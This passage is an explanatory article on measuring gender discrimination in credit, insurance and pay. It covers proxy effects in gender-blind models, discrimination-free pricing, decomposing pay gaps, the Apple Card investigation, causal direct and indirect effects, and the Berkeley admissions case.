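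Huang and Hooker applied both methods to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, with race as the protected attribute. The usual formula flagged none of the insurers, while their corrected one showed a statistically significant shift for all 34. For 16 of them, the shift also exceeded the threshold for concern that Huang and Hooker had set. They also propose requiring insurers to show that any disparity is within a set tolerance, since under the usual approach an insurer can pass simply because the sample is too small to reveal a problem. The data cover zip codes rather than individual drivers, so Huang and Hooker present the results only as an illustration and draw no conclusions about any particular insurer.

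A test on prices can also miss absorption altogether. Occupation completely determines the scores of the bank's blind model, so adding gender to an equation for those scores would leave occupation's coefficient at 0.297. The coefficient changes only when gender is added to an equation for the past approvals that the model was trained to predict. To find out whether a lender's or insurer's features have absorbed gender's effect, an auditor therefore needs data on outcomes, such as defaults or claims, as well as prices.

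### When a blind model overestimates women's risk

Leaving gender out can also cause the calibration error from the first section, where a model gave women and men the same risk although 8% of the women and 12% of the men defaulted. Suppose the bank's model predicts defaults instead of approvals, and that women and men default at those rates in both occupation groups because of a difference not recorded on the loan form. For the same 200 people, the blind model predicts a default rate of 9.5% in low-paid occupations, where most people are women, and 10.7% in well-paid ones, where most are men. Its predictions average 9.8% for women and 10.2% for men, so it overestimates women's risk by 1.8 percentage points and underestimates men's by the same amount.

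Occupation is a proxy here, because it is related to default only through gender. But it slightly helps women, because without it the model would predict 10% for everyone. A stronger proxy would bring the predictions closer to the true rates.

The blind model of approvals was also wrong about women. It gave them an average score of 52.5%, but the officers had approved 46% of them. If the officers had been unfair to women, that error was an improvement. A blind model's errors can therefore help or harm women, depending on which way the outcome differs between the sexes. To judge whether those errors are unfair, we need to know whether the recorded outcome is fair.

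### The audit of an online lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) reports this kind of overestimate at a large US online lending platform. The platform arranges unsecured personal loans, and software makes all decisions about approval and interest rates. US credit law forbids the platform to use gender or race. The data cover 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and include the borrowers' monthly repayments and all the variables that the platform used to assess risk.

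Their main test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, compares profits. A lender that judges risk correctly charges riskier borrowers enough extra interest to cover their extra defaults, so loans to women and men should earn about the same return. If loans to women earn more, the lender is charging women too much for their risk. Comparing interest rates or approval rates can't show this, because women and men may differ in risk.

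Default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender correctly approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most of the women have a risk of about 3% and most of the men about 8%, the men will default more often even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Loans to men and women should still be equally profitable if they are priced to match each person's risk.

Coots and colleagues measured profit as the annual rate of return, meaning the discount rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Average interest rates were almost the same, at 19.6% for women and 19.7% for men, but 10.5% of the women and 11.8% of the men defaulted. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so by this test the platform charged Black borrowers too little for their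 risk.

The difference between women and men could have had other causes. The platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, but men were the riskier group, so this policy should have made loans to men more profitable, not less. Men might also be better at shopping around and accept only good offers. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what loans would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. Loans to men would still have earned less. This estimate is less certain than the main result because it relies on predictions of how people who turned down loans would have repaid them.

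The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a blind model on the same variables. Its risk predictions were accurate for men, slightly too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Among borrowers whom the platform gave the same interest rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men, which suggests that the platform's score also overestimated women's risk.

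They next trained a model that included both race and gender. Its predictions matched actual default rates for women and men and for each racial group. With this model, the approval rate would rise by about 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by about 0.5 for men. Average interest rates would rise by 0.3 points for men and stay about the same for women, so women would gain mainly through more approvals. Because the model added race and gender together, these figures don't isolate the effect of adding gender.

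Adding gender barely improved the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk of default, raising the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. But a model without gender can rank borrowers nearly as well and still predict default rates that are too high for one group, and those rates determine the interest borrowers pay. A lender that judged its models by AUC would see almost no sign of this problem.

Coots and colleagues could not establish why women defaulted less than the gender-blind model predicted. They suggest one possible reason, that some groups may get more help from friends and relatives when money is short, which a loan form doesn't record.

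The platform didn't know borrowers' gender, so it estimated gender from first names, which introduces some error and left 17% of the funded borrowers unclassified. The profit test covers only people who received loans, so it would miss a lender that unfairly rejected some women but charged the others correctly. The study also covers only one lender. However, Liu and Liang (2025), summarised by Gies College of Business (2025), found that credit scores similarly overestimated women's risk among subprime borrowers, meaning people with poor credit records, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one platform.

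An earlier simulation by Stephanie Kelley, Anton Ovchinnikov and two colleagues also found that banning gender can harm women. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes how they trained models on public data under three sets of rules. The first let lenders collect gender and use it in their models, the second let them collect it but not use it as a feature, and the third banned both. Discrimination was significantly greater, and profits slightly lower, under the rules that banned the use of gender. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models under all three sets of rules, which the researchers attribute to how they chose the models' settings and features. The simulation let them change the rules while keeping everything else the same, but unlike the audit, it could not show what a real lender had charged.

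### Discrimination-free pricing

Lindholm and colleagues propose a way to keep occupation in a model while removing what it has absorbed from gender. The insurer or lender first fits a model that includes gender. For each customer, it then calculates one prediction as if the customer were a woman and another as if the customer were a man, and averages the two:

h(x) = m(x, woman) × w + m(x, man) × (1 − w)

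This differs from the formula for a blind model only in the weights. A blind model gives more weight to the prediction for women when the customer's occupation has a higher share of women. Here w is the same for everyone, so occupation no longer affects the price as a proxy for gender.

With equal weights, the bank's score for well-paid occupations is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70, and its score for low-paid ones is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. The table compares the three models.

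| Model of past approvals | Well-paid | Low-paid | Men's average | Women's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-aware | Men 80%, women 60% | Men 50%, women 40% | 68% | 46% | 22 points |
| Blind | 73.3% | 43.6% | 61.5% | 52.5% | 8.9 points |
| Discrimination-free | 70% | 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 7.5 points |

The gap shrinks only slightly, and it does so because men's scores fall. This improvement could also vanish if the bank used a cut-off to turn scores into decisions. If it approved everyone with a score above 50%, both the blind and the discrimination-free model would approve all the well-paid applicants and nobody else, and the gap would be 30 points.

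The method makes more difference when a feature predicts gender more strongly. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented example of health insurance in which 85% of smokers are women, and women claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. A model blind to gender predicts 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. With weights equal to the shares of women and men among all customers, the discrimination-free predictions are 0.200 and 0.184. About 70% of the gap between smokers and non-smokers in the blind model's predictions was therefore due to gender.

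These prices may not add up to the right total. In the smoking example they cover 110.77 of the 112 claims, and the bank's discrimination-free scores imply 112.5 approvals when there were 114. The most natural weights are the shares of each gender among the customers, according to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), but other weights can correct the total. For the bank, a weight of about 45% on the prediction for women would bring the total to 114.

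The method can also fail when a feature determines gender. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so the insurer has no data for predicting the claims of a man with that degree. It has to drop the feature or assume that claims would differ between women and men with the degree as they do among other customers.

The method needs data on gender, which lenders are often not allowed to collect. An insurer needs these data to fit the model but doesn't need to know a new customer's gender, since it calculates a prediction for each gender anyway. A lender could perhaps fit the model using only customers who volunteer their gender, although they may differ from the rest. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to data that disguise each person's protected attributes. Lindholm and colleagues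 accept that privacy remains a difficulty.

Another objection is that women and men still get different average scores. The bank's remaining 7.5-point gap exists because fewer women have well-paid occupations. The same four researchers respond in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) with an example in which a protected attribute tells the insurer nothing about claims once it knows two permitted features. One feature determines the expected claim, and the other affects only how much claims vary. A price equal to the expected claim seems free of proxy discrimination, but it fails three common tests of group fairness:

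- Demographic parity requires the same distribution of prices in each group.
- Equalised odds requires this among people with the same claims.
- Predictive parity requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims in each group.

They add that demographic parity would have odd effects on competition. An insurer could not use a feature that happened to correlate with gender among its customers, while a rival whose customers showed no such correlation could.

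The example shows that unequal averages don't prove a model uses proxies. The failure of predictive parity is less serious than it sounds, because people who pay the same price have the same average claims in every group, and only the spread differs. The reply also assumes that the permitted features are legitimate. If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, the bank's 7.5-point gap would partly result from discrimination, and averaging over gender would not remove it. Lindholm and colleagues say their method isn't meant to correct past or present injustice.

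### Blind to gender or accurate for each gender

Discrimination-free pricing can make predictions less accurate for women. In the example where 8% of women and 12% of men default, it predicts 10% for everyone, while the blind model's average for women was 9.8%, so removing the proxy slightly increases the overcharge. Only a gender-aware model gives women the correct 8%, and it does this by predicting different risks for women and men with identical records.

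Supporters of leaving gender out argue that people should not pay for the behaviour of others of their gender. California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, defended the state's 2019 ban on using gender to price car insurance by saying that premiums should depend on things drivers can control, ProgramBusiness reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *California Prohibits Auto Insurance Companies From Considering Gender When Setting Prices* (2019) also argued that premiums should reflect how people drive. On this view, it is unfair to charge a careful young man more because other young men crash, even if young men do crash more on average.

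Supporters of accuracy can reply that a gender-blind model also makes some people pay for others. If it overestimates women's risk and underestimates men's, women who repay their loans bear part of the cost of men's defaults. Coots and colleagues note that Congress wrote the US lending laws when individual loan officers had wide discretion. Hiding gender protects women from a prejudiced officer, but when a lender uses a model, it can leave them paying more than their risk justifies.

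Insurers also object that bans may disrupt the market. If low-risk customers have to subsidise high-risk ones, some may buy less cover or leave, and prices for the rest may rise. An insurance trade group told Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) that removing rating factors reduces the choices available to insurers and consumers. A spokeswoman for another group expected California's ban to change premiums by only about $25 a year, so severe disruption there seems unlikely.

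Neither using gender nor leaving it out consistently favours women. California's ban raised premiums for young women and lowered them for young men, and the audited lender's decision to leave gender out appears to have cost women money. But the Consumer Federation of America said insurers had charged women with good driving records more, on average, than similar men, though one of the trade groups disputed this.

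The case for using gender is strongest when the outcome is a reliable record of something that matters to the decision, such as whether a borrower repaid. It is much weaker when the outcome is a past human judgement, such as the bank's approvals, because a gender-aware model of those approvals would reproduce the entire 22-point gap, including any part due to prejudice.

A lender can also collect applicants' gender and use it only to check its model, not to decide on loans. If the model turns out to overestimate women's risk, the lender can look for the missing information that explains the difference. Coots and colleagues doubt that this will be easy, because nobody knows which information is missing. The check also has to cover smaller groups. *New research could deliver fairer insurance deals for customers*, from City St George's, describes a study of a real motor insurance model in which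 proxies had little effect across all customers but helped to raise the prices quoted to young drivers from one ethnic group.

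## Explained and unexplained differences between women and men

The bank approved 68% of the men and 46% of the women, and the women were less likely to have well-paid occupations. To see how much of the 22-point gap comes from occupation, suppose the women had kept their occupations but the bank had approved them at the men's rates. It would have approved 80% of the 30 women in well-paid occupations and 50% of the 70 in low-paid ones, or 59 women in all. The gap would have been 9 points, which is the *explained difference*, the part due to occupation. The other 13 points are the *unexplained difference*, which exists because the bank approved women less often than men in the same occupations.

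The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this calculation in 1955 as a way to compare rates between populations. In 1973 two economists, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, separately developed a version for wages that uses regression and can handle many features at once. For the bank, let x be the share of people in well-paid occupations, a the approval rate in low-paid occupations, and b the extra approval rate in well-paid ones. With m for men and w for women, the formula is

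gap = (x_m − x_w) × b_m + (a_m − a_w) + x_w × (b_m − b_w)

22 = (0.6 − 0.3) × 30 + (50 − 40) + 0.3 × (30 − 20) = 9 + 10 + 3

The first term is the explained difference, and the other two add up to the unexplained difference. With several features, each contributes a product to the first term, so an analyst can report how much of the gap is associated with occupation, how much with hours and so on. *Explained* has only a statistical meaning here. An analyst needs causal assumptions to claim that the gap would shrink by 9 points if women had the same occupations as men. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) discusses these assumptions.

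Only the total unexplained difference, 13 points, is worth reporting, because the way it splits into parts depends on an arbitrary choice. When the equation has a term for well-paid occupations, 10 points appear as a penalty on all women and 3 points as a smaller reward for having a well-paid job. Replacing that term with one for low-paid occupations changes the split to 20 − 7, though the total is still 13. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) includes the same warning about its own decomposition.

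### Men's rates or women's rates

We could equally apply the women's approval rates to the men, leaving the men's occupations unchanged. The bank would then have approved 60% of the 60 men in well-paid occupations and 40% of the other 40, or 52 men. Measured this way, occupation explains only 6 of the 22 points, and 16 are unexplained. Occupation explains less because a well-paid job raised a woman's approval rate by 20 points, compared with 30 for a man.

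Analysts have proposed several compromises, which give yet more answers:

| Yardstick | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's approval rates | 9 | 13 |
| Women's approval rates | 6 | 16 |
| Midpoint of the two | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Regression on everyone, including gender | 7.6 | 14.4 |
| Regression on everyone, leaving gender out | 8.9 | 13.1 |

The last of these is clearly flawed because occupation's coefficient has absorbed some of the officers' preference for men, which is then counted as explained. The others are harder to choose between. According to *Wage gap between men and women in Tunisia* (2015), the choice depends on whether the analyst assumes discrimination against women or favouritism towards men. If the officers judged men normally and marked women down, the men's rates show how the bank would have treated everyone without discrimination, but if they judged women normally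 and favoured men, the women's rates show this. We can't tell from the bank's files which happened, so they give us no reason to prefer either set of rates.

In the bank's case, occupation widened the gap by either yardstick. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for cases where the choice of yardstick changes whether a factor widens or narrows the gap. They compared hospital deaths among women and men in 139 subsets of intensive-care patient records. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. With the women's death rates as the yardstick, the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 of those points. With the men's, it explained −0.7 points, meaning that the men's condition should have made them slightly less likely to die. A doctor might look for reasons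 why men arrive sicker after seeing only the first result, but not after seeing only the second.

That example is less striking than it sounds, because neither the −0.7 nor the gap of 3.5 points was statistically distinguishable from zero. With ordinary linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets, but only 2 of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. More flexible models produced more reversals. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, produced 76, of which 19 were significant. Reversals were rare in the US labour-force data that Quintero and colleagues also examined. In the bank's files, the explained part would change sign only if a well-paid job raised men's chances of approval and lowered women's, which seems unlikely.

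Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both results. They object to averaging them because an average could hide that the two have opposite signs. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, yet they found many published papers that give only one result and no reason for leaving out the other.

### What explains the gap in pay

Economists have used the method mostly to study pay. The best-known US example is Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn's *The Gender Wage Gap* (2017). In 2010, women working full time earned about 21% less per hour than men working full time. Blau and Kahn controlled for education, experience, region, race, union membership, industry and occupation, which reduced the gap to about 8%. Occupation accounted for about a third of the original gap and industry for nearly a fifth. Education explained none of the gap, because by then the women had slightly more education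 than the men.

Germany's statistical office, Destatis, has published a decomposition of the country's 2025 gender pay gap. Women earned an average of €22.81 an hour and men €27.05, a raw gap of 16%. According to Destatis' *Quality of employment Gender Pay Gap*, the raw gap does not measure the difference between women and men with comparable jobs, education and work histories. osna.fm's *German Gender Pay Gap Remains Stubbornly High* reports the office's breakdown but misdates the figures to 2024. In the table, the line for other features is what remains after subtracting the rest.

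| Germany, 2025 | Euros an hour | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time work | 0.81 | 19% |
| Industry and occupation | 0.75 | 18% |
| Skill level of the job | 0.55 | 13% |
| Other recorded features | 0.42 | 10% |
| Unexplained | 1.71 | 40% |
| Total | 4.24 | 100% |

The unexplained €1.71 is about 6% of men's hourly pay, and newspapers report this percentage as the *adjusted* pay gap. A reader may therefore see the same result described as "women earn 6% less for comparable work" and as "40% of the gap is unexplained".

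Industry and occupation explain 18% of the German gap but about half of the gap Blau and Kahn studied. How much one feature explains depends on which others are in the equation, and the German breakdown counts part-time work and skill level separately. Both overlap with occupation, since some occupations offer mostly part-time jobs and some need more skill than others. The lower German figure therefore doesn't show that occupation matters less in Germany.

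Controls can also widen a gap. In eastern Germany, women earned 5% less than men before adjustment and 9% less after it, according to osna.fm. PTA IN LOVE's *Gehaltslücke* reports a similar pattern for 2024, with figures of 5% and 8%. Based on their recorded features, women in the east should have earned slightly more than men, so the gap between women and men in comparable work is larger than the raw gap.

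In neighbouring Austria, the raw gap was 17.6% in 2024, and Statistik Austria (2026) attributes only about a third of it to structural differences such as industry and occupation. The unexplained part is whatever remains after the available controls, so two statistical offices that record different features will get different remainders even if employers behave identically. The Austrian figure is therefore not enough to conclude that Austrian employers discriminate more than German ones.

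*Women are being paid less than men in Germany* (The Star, 2026) reports that Destatis regards its unexplained pay gap of 6% as an upper limit on discrimination by employers. The office's data don't record career breaks in detail, and it suspects that these account for part of the 6%. That is a good reason to think that the 6% includes more than discrimination, but it is an upper limit only if employers' discrimination hasn't affected the features that the office controlled for. If some employers passed women over for skilled work, the resulting loss of pay is in the 13% that skill level explains. Controlling for the missing features could also raise the figure, as controlling for the recorded ones does in eastern Germany.

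### The dispute over controls

A *tainted variable*, which economists also call a bad control, is a control that discrimination has shaped. People who analyse pay and lending have disagreed for decades about whether to use such controls, and the dispute involves several separate issues.

Those who favour controlling for occupation argue that a bank isn't responsible for its applicants' occupations, which schools, families and earlier employers influenced long before anyone applied for a loan. Occupation may also affect whether someone can repay, and a bank that ignored it would lend to people who then default, which harms the borrowers as well as the bank. They conclude that an auditor checking whether the bank treats women fairly should compare women and men in the same occupations. An auditor who looked only at the raw gap could blame the bank for what employers had done. The auditor could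 also clear a prejudiced bank whose female applicants happened to have better jobs than its male ones, just as the raw gap in eastern Germany makes pay there look nearly equal.

US lending law largely follows this reasoning. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) explains that a plaintiff usually can't rely on simply comparing approval rates. Higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, and federal agencies prefer statistics that control for whatever determines creditworthiness.

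The argument from responsibility is much weaker when the decision-maker helped to produce the feature. Suppose the two occupation groups were instead two grades in one company, which pays everyone in the higher grade £50,000 and everyone in the lower grade £30,000. With 60% of the men and 30% of the women in the higher grade, men would earn £42,000 on average and women £36,000. If men were more likely to be in the higher grade only because the company preferred to promote them, its discrimination would have caused the entire £6,000 gap, but an analyst who controlled for grade would find no gap.

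Past salary raises a similar problem. An employer might offer every recruit 10% more than their last job paid. A woman whose previous employer underpaid her would then remain underpaid, and controlling for past salary would make the new employer's offers to women and men look equal. The new employer didn't cause the underpayment, but it chose a rule that passes it on. It is fair to ask whether the employer needed that rule, but controlling for past salary prevents the analyst from asking.

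A tainted control can also distort the remaining comparison. If women had to be better than men to win promotion, the women in the higher grade will on average be more able than the men. Women paid the same as men in that grade would then be underpaid for their ability, but the adjusted figures would show no pay gap.

Critics of controls argue that an adjusted gap includes only the discrimination that happened at the last stage. A woman can be steered away from engineering at school, passed over for promotion and then refused a loan because her income is low, and each institution can show that it treated her like anyone else with the same record. Measuring the total effect of discrimination on women requires adding up all of these stages, and controlling for occupation removes most of them from the total.

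Dropping the control for occupation causes the opposite error, because it counts every difference in occupation as discrimination, including any that women and men would have chosen anyway. Critics can reasonably answer that many such choices aren't free, for instance when a mother takes a part-time job because she can't find childcare, but this doesn't show that the bank, or any employer, discriminated. The raw gap is therefore no better a measure of discrimination than the adjusted gap.

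Much of this disagreement disappears once the analyst says whose conduct is at issue. For the bank's loan officers, occupation is a reasonable control if it helps predict repayment. For the company, grade is a bad control unless the analyst also checks whether women and men with similar records had the same chance of promotion. Nobody should use either adjusted gap to estimate the total discrimination women face. For example, Destatis presents the German figure of 6% as an upper limit on discrimination by employers, but employers decide who gets the skilled jobs as well as what those jobs pay.

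### Explained differences in algorithms

Computer scientists faced the same question when they tried to remove discrimination from training data. Faisal Kamiran and Indrė Žliobaitė, in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), argued that a model should not have to fully equalise approval rates. If fewer women than men have well-paid occupations, and occupation is a legitimate reason for approval rates to differ, a bank could equalise the overall rates only by favouring women over men in the same occupation. They called the legitimate part of the difference explainable discrimination and proposed removing only the rest.

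To measure the explainable part, they assume that without discrimination the approval rate in each occupation would be midway between the actual rates for women and men. For the bank, this gives 70% in well-paid occupations and 45% in low-paid ones, the same as its discrimination-free scores. By this measure, which is the midpoint yardstick again, 7.5 points are explainable and 14.5 are not.

One of their methods corrects the training data by changing past decisions until men and women in each occupation are approved at the same target rate. In well-paid occupations, for example, it would change six men from approved to rejected and three women from rejected to approved, choosing borderline cases. A model trained on the corrected data then has no preference for men to learn. But the method assumes that occupation is a legitimate reason for approval rates to differ. If the user chooses an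 explanatory variable that itself reflects discrimination, the method will preserve that discrimination.

*Conditional demographic parity* is a test based on the same idea. Unlike ordinary demographic parity, it requires equal rates of favourable decisions only among women and men with the same legitimate features. The bank's officers fail the test when occupation is the legitimate feature, because they approved women less often than men in both occupation groups. A rule that approved everyone in a well-paid occupation and rejected everyone else would pass, even though the overall gap between women and men would be 30 points.

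Huang and Hooker applied the conditional test to the 34 Illinois car insurers they studied, and all 34 failed. After controlling for risk and geography, they found that drivers in minority zip codes paid $34 to $158 a year more than drivers in white zip codes. When a sample is too small to show whether a difference is within their tolerance, they record the result as "insufficient information" rather than a pass. According to Huang and Hooker, the statistics that regulators in Colorado and New York have specified for insurers already correspond to this test and the test for proxies, although neither regulator names the criterion.

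Auditors still need to decide which features are legitimate controls. They often control for everything the decision-maker used because they are afraid of leaving out something important. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (2018), Jongbin Jung and colleagues warn against this, since a feature may have influenced the decision without being relevant to its legitimate purpose. Controlling for such a feature makes an unjustified disparity look justified, a problem they call *included-variable bias*.

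In their alternative, *risk-adjusted regression*, the auditor first uses all the available information to estimate each person's risk, such as the probability that an applicant will default. The auditor then compares decisions about women and men who have the same estimated risk, with no other controls. Occupation can still explain part of a gap in approvals, but only to the extent that it predicts default. Jung and colleagues demonstrated the method on police stops in New York, where the decision was whether to frisk a pedestrian and the risk was that the pedestrian had a weapon.

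Suppose repayment records showed a 10% default rate among both women and men in both occupation groups. All applicants would then have the same risk, and the risk-adjusted gap would be the full 22 points. The regression that controls for occupation gives only 14.4 points. The 7.6-point difference would be included-variable bias, because the bank would have had no good reason to prefer people in well-paid occupations.

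This improves on controlling for everything because it measures how relevant occupation is instead of leaving that to argument. But it needs reliable data on outcomes, and a bank usually has repayment records only for the people it approved. A risk estimate can also be wrong for one sex. The online lender that Coots and colleagues audited appears to have overestimated women's risk, so an auditor who adjusted for the lender's own risk score would have excused some unequal treatment.

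Risk adjustment also doesn't solve the problem of tainted variables. If employers underpay women, and people with less money default more often, the underpayment raises women's estimated risk. The method treats the resulting difference in approvals as justified, because it removes controls that are irrelevant to repayment but not those that are relevant for an unjust reason.

### The Apple Card investigation

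Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in the US in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and set each credit limit. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he, too, had received a much better offer than his wife. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

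New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It examined several thousand pages of documents, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The regulator found no evidence that the bank had deliberately discriminated or that a neutral policy had unlawfully disadvantaged women, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

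The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained. The bank cited credit scores, debt, income, missed payments, how much of their available credit people were using, and other parts of their credit history. Many of the complaints came from couples who thought that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. The spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

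This answers the original complaint well. A couple can share all their money and still have very different credit records, so a 20-fold difference between two spouses doesn't show that the bank treated women differently from men with similar records. A handful of couples also couldn't show whether women in general got worse terms.

The regression is harder to evaluate. The regulator did not publish the overall gap between women and men, the list of controls, or the results for each control, so nobody can calculate how much of any gap the controls explained. It also didn't say how it knew applicants' sex. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their sex except to test their own compliance, and Kumar and colleagues report that few lenders ask for that purpose.

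The finding may also reveal less about the bank than it seems to. According to the regulator, the bank's model didn't consider prohibited characteristics such as sex. If the regression controlled for every feature the model did use, it would have found little or no difference between the sexes, however much those features disadvantaged women. It would still have been a useful check that the bank wasn't secretly using sex. To learn whether the bank gave the features appropriate weight, the regulator would have needed to compare predicted with actual defaults for each sex, and it reported no such comparison.

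The regulator also did not report looking for a different set of features that would predict default equally well while disadvantaging women less. Kumar and colleagues explain that under US law, a lender can defend a policy that disadvantages one group by showing a business need for it, but a plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory alternative was available. The bank had tried using one additional source of information, past purchases of Apple devices, to give some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance. It dropped the scheme after concluding that these data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

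The controls probably reflected discrimination too. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged in its report that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination against women, and that a lender can pass on the effects of that discrimination while obeying the law. A wife whose name isn't on the mortgage builds no credit history from the payments, even if her salary covers half of them. The regulator advised couples to consider this when they take out a mortgage, and it called for stronger laws on credit scoring and lending discrimination.

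## Direct and indirect effects of gender

At the men's approval rates, occupation explained 9 points of the bank's 22-point gap and left 13 unexplained. At the women's rates, it explained 6 and left 16. To call any of these points an effect of gender, we have to ask how the bank would have treated the same people if their gender had been different, and whether their occupations would have been different too.

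Let Y be the bank's decision (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and M the applicant's occupation. Y(man) is the decision an applicant would get as a man, and M(man) is the occupation they would have as a man. Y(man, M(woman)) is the decision they would get if the bank treated them as a man but they had the occupation they would have had as a woman. Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to imagine a person with a different gender, and we discuss this objection in a later section.

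### Four effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the last two effects in the table their general definitions. He acknowledges in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) that they build on work in epidemiology. E stands for the average over all applicants.

| Effect | Formula | In plain English | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(man)] − E[Y(woman)] | How much the approval rate would rise if everyone went from being a woman to being a man, with whatever change of occupation followed | 22 points |
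| Controlled direct | E[Y(man, m)] − E[Y(woman, m)] | The same change if everyone had one chosen occupation, m | 20 points (well-paid), 10 (low-paid) |
| Natural direct | E[Y(man, M(woman))] − E[Y(woman)] | The rise if the bank treated women as men but they kept their own occupations | 13 points |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(woman, M(man))] − E[Y(woman)] | The rise if women had the occupations they would have had as men but the bank still treated them as women | 6 points |

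Pearl uses a medical example to distinguish controlled direct effects from natural ones. A patient takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is calculated with aspirin held at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not the patient takes the drug.

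The bank's figures assume no confounding, so that nothing else influences both occupation and approval, or either of them together with gender. The next section asks when that is reasonable. On this assumption, we can calculate the natural effects from the table of past decisions by adding up over the two occupation groups:

natural direct effect = Σ [P(approved | man, m) − P(approved | woman, m)] × P(m | woman)

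= 20 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 13

natural indirect effect = Σ P(approved | woman, m) × [P(m | man) − P(m | woman)]

= 60 × 0.3 − 40 × 0.3 = 6

These add up to 19 points, 3 short of the full 22. The other 3 points come from an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of occupation depends on gender. A well-paid job raises a man's chance of approval by 30 points and a woman's by 20. Men are 30 percentage points more likely to have such a job, so the interaction adds 30% of the 10-point difference, which is 3 points.

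If the bank first told its officers to treat women as they treat men, the women's approval rate would rise by 13 points, from 46% to 59%. If women then got the same jobs as men, it would rise by another 9 points, to 68%. If the jobs changed first, the rate would rise by only 6 points, then by another 16 when the officers changed. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from man to woman. Here that is 13 − (−9) = 22 points. If a well-paid job raised the approval rate by the same number of points for both sexes, the order would make no difference.

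A US appeals court came close to defining the direct effect in 1996. It held in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* that an employment discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race, age or sex had been different and all else had been equal. Pearl treats this test as a natural direct effect. Pearl also gives the indirect effect a practical meaning, as the difference in hiring that would remain if employers could not ask about gender and had no other way to tell.

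Loan officers have another clue, occupation. If they stopped seeing gender and applied the men's approval rates to everyone, a gap of 9 points would remain. With the women's rates, the gap would be 6 points. The gender-blind model in the third section treats a woman and a man in the same occupation alike, so gender has no direct effect on its scores, but it still used occupation partly as a proxy for gender. A finding of no direct effect therefore doesn't rule out that a model uses occupation as a proxy.

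### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known argument about a direct effect of gender concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) examined 12,763 applications. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. It admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if the rates had been equal, a shortfall far too large to be due to chance.

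Each department chose its own students, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments where they could compare the sexes, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation was that women and men had applied to different departments. Almost two-thirds of the applicants to English were women, compared with 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. Machismatics has 400 male and 200 female applicants and admits half of each group. Social warfare has 150 male and 450 female applicants and admits a third of each. Each department treats the sexes identically,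 but together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

When Bickel and colleagues calculated the expected number of women separately for each department, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected. In the previous four years, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) reproduces the figures for the six largest departments, which also show the reversal.

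| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
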